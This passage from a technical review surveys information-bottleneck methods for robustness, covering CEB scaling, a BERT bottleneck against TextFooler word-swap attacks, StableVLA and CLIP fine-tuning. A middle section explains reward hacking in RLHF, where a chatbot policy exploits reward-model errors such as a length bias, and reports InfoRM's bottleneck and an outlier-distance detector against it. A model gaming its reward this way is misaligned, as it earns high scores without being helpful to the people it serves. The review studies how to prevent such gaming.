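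The 2025 results fit this account in part. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that the number of images matters less than which images they are, and that the choice between supervised, self-supervised and caption-based training has a limited effect. But Zimmerli and colleagues stress careful selection, whereas Fang and colleagues stress variety. The Zimmerli average also mixes the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R with colour changes and geometric patterns. Zimmerli and colleagues did not compute effective robustness. Their success rate counts only images that a model first got right, which removes only part of a more accurate model's advantage.

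### Using scale and a constraint together

Developers can combine CEB with a larger model, since the CEB penalty changes the loss at the end of the network, while extra width and depth change the layers before it. On ImageNet-C, doubling the ResNet-50's width gained 2.4 points and CEB gained 2.3, but together they gained 6.6. Extra depth gained 7.0 points alone and 9.4 with CEB, about the sum of the separate gains. The wide 50-layer network with CEB and the wide 152-layer network without it both scored 57.8.

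It is harder to predict whether a constraint would still help at much larger sizes. In the scaling law for adversarial training, part of the loss comes from limited model size and data, and the rest, E, remains however much both grow. A constraint's benefit would fade with scale if it reduced the first part, but would last if it reduced E. Bartoldson and colleagues trained no networks with an information penalty, so their fits cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

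The studies also don't establish which approach gives more robustness for the same training compute. Relative to one training run of the ordinary ResNet-50, the wide version takes about 4 times the compute and the 152-layer version about 3 times. A single CEB run takes about the same compute as the ordinary ResNet-50, but Fischer and Alemi trained ten to choose ρ, which took about 10 times as much. CEB therefore needs the least compute if a developer already knows a good ρ, but the most if the whole search is counted. Developers may also have to repeat the search at each model size, because the selected ρ ranged from 6 for the ResNet-50 to 2 for the wide ResNet-152.

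A comparison at equal computation would also need an ordinary ResNet-50 that used the extra computation for longer training, more images or a search over other regularizers. The 2020 experiments did not include one. The 36 models in the 2025 study come from many developers with different training recipes, and the study's formulas use parameters and images rather than computation. The constraint has a clearer advantage after training, because a deeper or wider network needs more computation every time someone uses it.

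## Information constraints in pretrained language, vision and robot models

Most developers now adapt a large pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. These networks were trained without an information constraint, so developers have to add any constraint after pretraining. Researchers have tried this with language, vision and robot models. Some limit the information with a noisy code and a penalty, as in VIB. Others add a deterministic module that is only inspired by the information bottleneck, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of limiting information.

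### A bottleneck layer on BERT

BERT is a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) put a noisy code of 100 or 200 dimensions between BERT's output and the classifier and added a VIB penalty with β = 0.1. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) or whole film reviews (IMDB), and the topic of news stories (AG News).

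Text attacks replace or misspell words, since an attacker can't shift a word by 3% as one can a pixel. The attack TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find those that matter most to the correct answer, then swaps them for words of similar meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent when TextFooler may change up to 15% of the words. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the numbers representing each word.

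| Dataset | BERT | BERT with bottleneck | FreeLB | FreeLB with bottleneck | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 34.6 |
| AG News | 9.1 | 68.6 | 13.6 | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| IMDB | 0.8 | 52.2 | 38.3 | 64.3 | 48.2 |

Adding the bottleneck changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The FreeLB columns compare adversarial training with and without the bottleneck, a comparison most image studies of adversarial training lack, and there the bottleneck raised accuracy under attack by 11 to 57 points. Zhang and colleagues claim to beat all earlier defences, but the bottleneck alone did so in 10 of 12 comparisons. Two adversarially trained models beat it on AG News under an attack that uses BERT to choose replacement words.

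TextFooler uses the model's predicted probabilities, not its gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain these gains, but misleading probabilities could. If deleting any single word barely changes the prediction, the attack has little information about which words to replace, even when some combination of replacements would fool the classifier. The researchers ran four standard attacks but none designed for the bottleneck. When they removed the limit on the number of changed words, accuracy on attacked SST-2 sentences fell to 21.1% with the bottleneck and 5.6% without it.

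Zhang and colleagues also varied β from 0 to 6 on SST-2. Accuracy under attack rose and then fell, so the benefit depended on the penalty's weight, unlike the robustness that Alemi and colleagues saw at β = 0. But Zhang and colleagues describe their layer at β = 0 as an ordinary linear layer, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise.

*Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) used VIB with pretrained language models to reduce overfitting when a task has few labelled examples. C-BYOL's largest gain on images also came with few labels.

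### Bottleneck objectives for larger language models

Later work with larger models often describes its methods as information bottlenecks but doesn't use a noisy code. A common way to fine-tune a language model is to penalize the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the model it started from. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) interprets this penalty as an upper bound on the information the model keeps about its prompt, and argues that the penalty teaches the model to ignore incidental phrasing.

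That interpretation has the same flaw as treating feature matching in distillation as compression. The starting model's output depends on the prompt, so a fine-tuned model that copies that output has zero penalty, however much information the output contains about the prompt. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, which may be useful for other reasons.

*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives an objective for models that reason step by step, then replaces it with something cheaper. With the recommended setting, the exact term for each token (a word or part of a word) is

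2 · (entropy given the correct answer) − (entropy without it)

Computing the first entropy would require generating extra text with the correct answer supplied. Since this entropy lies between zero and the second entropy H, the whole term lies between −H and +H, so its sign is unknown. The practical version takes the sign from the token's advantage, a measure of how much better than average the sampled answer scored. It encourages varied choices at tokens with a high advantage and discourages them elsewhere. This changes one line of the training code and does not limit any internal representation.

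*Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies an information bottleneck to language models that memorize their programming examples. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) aims to make models that combine images and text robust to 27 types of distribution shift by changing their training objective.

*VIB-Probe* (Feiran Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies an actual VIB penalty, but only to a small detector and not to the large vision-language model. The detector reads the outputs of the model's attention heads and predicts whether the generated text contradicts the image. It samples its code from a Gaussian during training and uses the mean afterwards.

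VIB-Probe beat the best earlier detector on each of four benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.0 points of area under the ROC curve, averaged over four models. This area is the chance that a detector gives a false statement a higher risk score than a true one. The comparison is between complete detectors, so the gain may not come from the compression.

### Reward models and the shift that optimization creates

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot, called the policy, then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability

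1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When a reward model scores one response 1 point above another, it predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Suppose the model has learned to add half a point for every 100 extra words. If the responses it trained on differ in length by about 50 words, length shifts a score by only 0.25 points, which turns an even choice into a 56% preference for the longer response. But a policy that learns to write 1,000 extra words gains 5 points without becoming more helpful. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization.

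This shift differs from the natural shifts discussed earlier because training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. It is also milder than an adversarial attack, because the reward model's errors must be exploitable across many prompts.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, give the reward model a bottleneck. A language model computes the mean and spread of a Gaussian code for each response, and a small network computes the score from a sample of that code. The loss for a pair is

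−log(predicted probability of the human choice) + β · (KL for the chosen response + KL for the rejected one)

Each KL term compares a code distribution with the same zero-centred Gaussian. The paper states the same goal as CEB, to penalize only residual information, but these terms are VIB's penalty, which also applies to information about the preference. InfoRM therefore limits information in the sense that training penalizes an upper bound on it.

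Miao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters so that they could tell when a policy had gone wrong. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to about 20,000 instructions. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, sometimes after reversing 25% of them, and then trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against each small model.

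With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the policy's score from that model kept rising while its gold score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. The reversed labels made overoptimization markedly worse for the standard model but did not destabilize InfoRM.

The result with reversed labels is what one would expect from a bottleneck. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, even knowing the gold preference perfectly gives only 0.19 bits about the recorded label. To learn which labels are wrong, a network has to recognize individual pairs. Telling 20,000 pairs apart takes about 14 bits, and a penalty discourages the network from encoding that much information.

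It is less clear that a bottleneck removes features such as length. Miao and colleagues define spurious features as ones that correlate with the labels without reflecting what people want, but the objective rewards correlation with the labels, so the strongest biases are the hardest to remove this way. For example, the code might keep or drop one bit that records which response is longer. With a β of 0.1, the objective favors keeping that bit only if it adds more than 0.1 bits of information about the label. If the longer response wins 56% of the time, the bit gives 0.01 bits about the label and is dropped. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, the bit gives 0.28 bits and is kept, unless other features already supply that information.

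The simulation compared InfoRM with a standard reward model, the same model with a KL penalty on the policy, and an ensemble of reward models. None of these used a noisy code without the information penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty itself produced InfoRM's advantage.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build on a side effect of the bottleneck. When they plotted InfoRM's codes, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from those the policy had written before reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper had found no such outliers in a reward model without a bottleneck. They measure the distance with

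D² = (s − m)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · (s − m)

where s is the response's code, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the earlier codes. With independent dimensions, D² is the sum of the squared distances in standard deviations. In a two-dimensional Gaussian code, only 1% of ordinary responses have a D² above 9.2, and a response 3 standard deviations out in both dimensions has a D² of 18. The share of responses beyond the 1% threshold serves as a warning sign during training.

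They also penalize this distance in the policy's reward. The usual KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, while the new one permits any wording whose code stays in the normal range. More importantly, it applies to the responses the policy is currently writing, which the bottleneck's own penalty did not cover. Miao and colleagues report that the outlier pattern appeared across 4 language models and 15 datasets, and that adding the distance penalty produced better chatbots than InfoRM alone. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative responses and judged the chatbots, so these results depend on its judgement. A response can also avoid the penalty if it gets an undeserved score with a normal-looking code.

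### StableVLA, a robot model with a gate

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. A small network called the projector converts the image features into a form the language model can use. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupted images disrupt the features most at the projector, and they replaced the projector in an existing model called VLA-Adapter.

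The new module measures how strongly each pair of feature channels varies together across the image. It passes each measurement through a sigmoid to get a gate between 0 and 1, then uses the gates to mix the channels. The gates are meant to suppress sensor noise, on the assumption that noise affects channels independently while the contents of a scene affect many channels together.

In the main formula, a channel unrelated to the others gets a gate of 0.5, the sigmoid of zero, so half of it gets through. Fu and colleagues state that this gate is near zero. The derivation in their appendix subtracts a learned threshold before applying the sigmoid, and with a threshold of 4, the gate would be 0.02.

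The gate is derived from the information bottleneck objective under Gaussian assumptions, but the finished module has no noisy code and is trained without an information penalty. An ordinary projector runs beside the gated path and passes on the image features unfiltered. The experiments therefore test a gate that is only motivated by the bottleneck.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups, with up to 19 kinds of image corruption that were absent from training. The table shows the average of the four groups' success rates, in percent. On clean images, all four models succeeded in 95% to 97% of attempts.

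| Model | Parameters | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 76.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 89.1 | 80.8 | 67.4 |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 3 billion | 87.2 | 78.9 | 62.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 86.0 | 74.9 | 58.9 |

Across the three corruption severities, StableVLA beat VLA-Adapter by 20.6 percentage points, which Fu and colleagues report as a relative gain of 35.2%. It also slightly outperformed two much larger models trained on far more robot data. On clean images, its performance was almost the same as VLA-Adapter's.

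Some of the improvement may come from other changes. For three of the four task groups, training randomly switched off the ordinary projector 30% or 40% of the time, and this dropout is itself a kind of noise. Dropout can't explain all of the improvement, because the fourth group had none and still improved from 26.2% to 45.3% at the highest severity. The researchers also tuned the dropout and batch size separately for different task groups, while VLA-Adapter's results came from its published versions.

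Results on a second simulator, CALVIN, fit the noise-filtering account poorly. Under corruption, the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose only from 1.96 to 2.13. At severity 3, StableVLA did worse than VLA-Adapter under all four kinds of pixel noise and much better under blur. Removing the ordinary projector cut the score on clean images from 4.17 to 1.64, so the gated path on its own evidently lost detail that the robot needed.

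Fu and colleagues tested four tasks on a real robot with digital noise and blur, oil on the camera lens, and a plastic cover over the lens. VLA-Adapter's success rate fell by 25 to 49 percentage points and StableVLA's by 13 to 18. OpenPi-0.5 fell by 30 to 42 points but started from a higher success rate, and it still succeeded more often than StableVLA on three of the four tasks. Each model had only ten attempts per task under each condition, so one attempt changes a success rate by 10 points.

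### Layer-by-layer penalties in frozen vision models

Visual prompt tuning adapts a vision transformer without changing its weights. Training adjusts only the final classifier and a few extra inputs, called prompts, at some or all of the layers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, propose that early layers should keep local detail and later ones should discard what the task doesn't need. Their method adds three terms to the loss:

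- A "compression" term penalizes correlations between different features in a layer.
- A "sufficiency" term divides the spread within classes by the distance between class averages, so it falls as the classes separate.
- A path term penalizes a layer whose combined score on the other two is much worse than that of the layer before.

All three act on deterministic features, and Li and colleagues say that none of them estimates mutual information. The compression term can even have the opposite effect. Two Gaussian features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9 have 1.2 bits less joint entropy than two uncorrelated ones, so removing the correlation leaves room for more information.

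The method nevertheless did better than ordinary prompt tuning, especially on difficult data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Prompt tuning | With the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Corrupted images | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| Shifted domain | 69.8 | 73.2 |
| Few labels | 66.9 | 70.5 |
| Background only | 67.8 | 63.4 |

The gain is more than 3 points under corruption and shift but only 0.7 on standard images, which is a sign of extra robustness and not just a better classifier. The drop on background-only images suggests less reliance on scenery, though 63.4% is still high for images without the object.

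The robustness test compares only the complete method with plain prompt tuning, so it doesn't show which term helped. On clean images from a benchmark of 19 varied tasks, the compression term alone raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the type of task. The full method's gain also depends on the baseline. On tasks about counting, position and orientation, it was 3.8 points over the prompt tuning in this experiment but 8.2 over the weaker version in the main comparison.

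### Protecting CLIP's features during fine-tuning

CLIP gets most of its robustness from varied training images, and ordinary fine-tuning can reduce that robustness. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to preserve CLIP's existing features, whereas a bottleneck is meant to remove some.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each CLIP code as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A fire truck might activate features for a ladder, red paint and wheels. The method then fine-tunes CLIP with two added penalties. One grows when a change in the code can't be expressed through the dictionary, and the other grows when an image activates a feature that it didn't activate before fine-tuning.

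The autoencoder always keeps the same number of features active, so a new feature must replace an old one. Penalizing additions therefore also discourages removals. The model can still give more weight to the ladder and less to the red paint. Nothing limits the number of bits in CLIP's code, and the autoencoder is not used after training.

In the table, the shifted average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-v2 and a set of sketches. The last column is the overlap with the features active before fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

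| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted average | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 | 100 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 19 |
| Averaging the weights before and after | 81.7 | 64.4 | 43 |
| Penalty on squared change in the code | 82.8 | 64.5 | 67 |
| Sparse-autoencoder penalties | 82.9 | 64.6 | 78 |

Ordinary fine-tuning replaced most of the features and gained 13 points on ImageNet but nothing under shift. This agrees with earlier evidence that training on a narrow target can discard features that remain useful elsewhere. But the three protective methods differ by only 0.2 points under shift, although their feature overlap ranges from 43% to 78%. Preventing large changes in general therefore seems to matter more than preserving particular features. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over the simple penalty marginal.

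The simple penalty keeps CLIP's code near its starting point, roughly as the KL penalty does for a language model's output. The prompt-tuning method goes further by freezing the original weights. Each of these methods can preserve pretrained robustness without reducing the information in a representation.

The sparse-autoencoder penalties had a clearer advantage on datasets where CLIP initially performed poorly. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, they scored 38.1 on a measure that weights all species equally, compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. On satellite images, the two methods tied at 42.8% accuracy for the worst-performing group.
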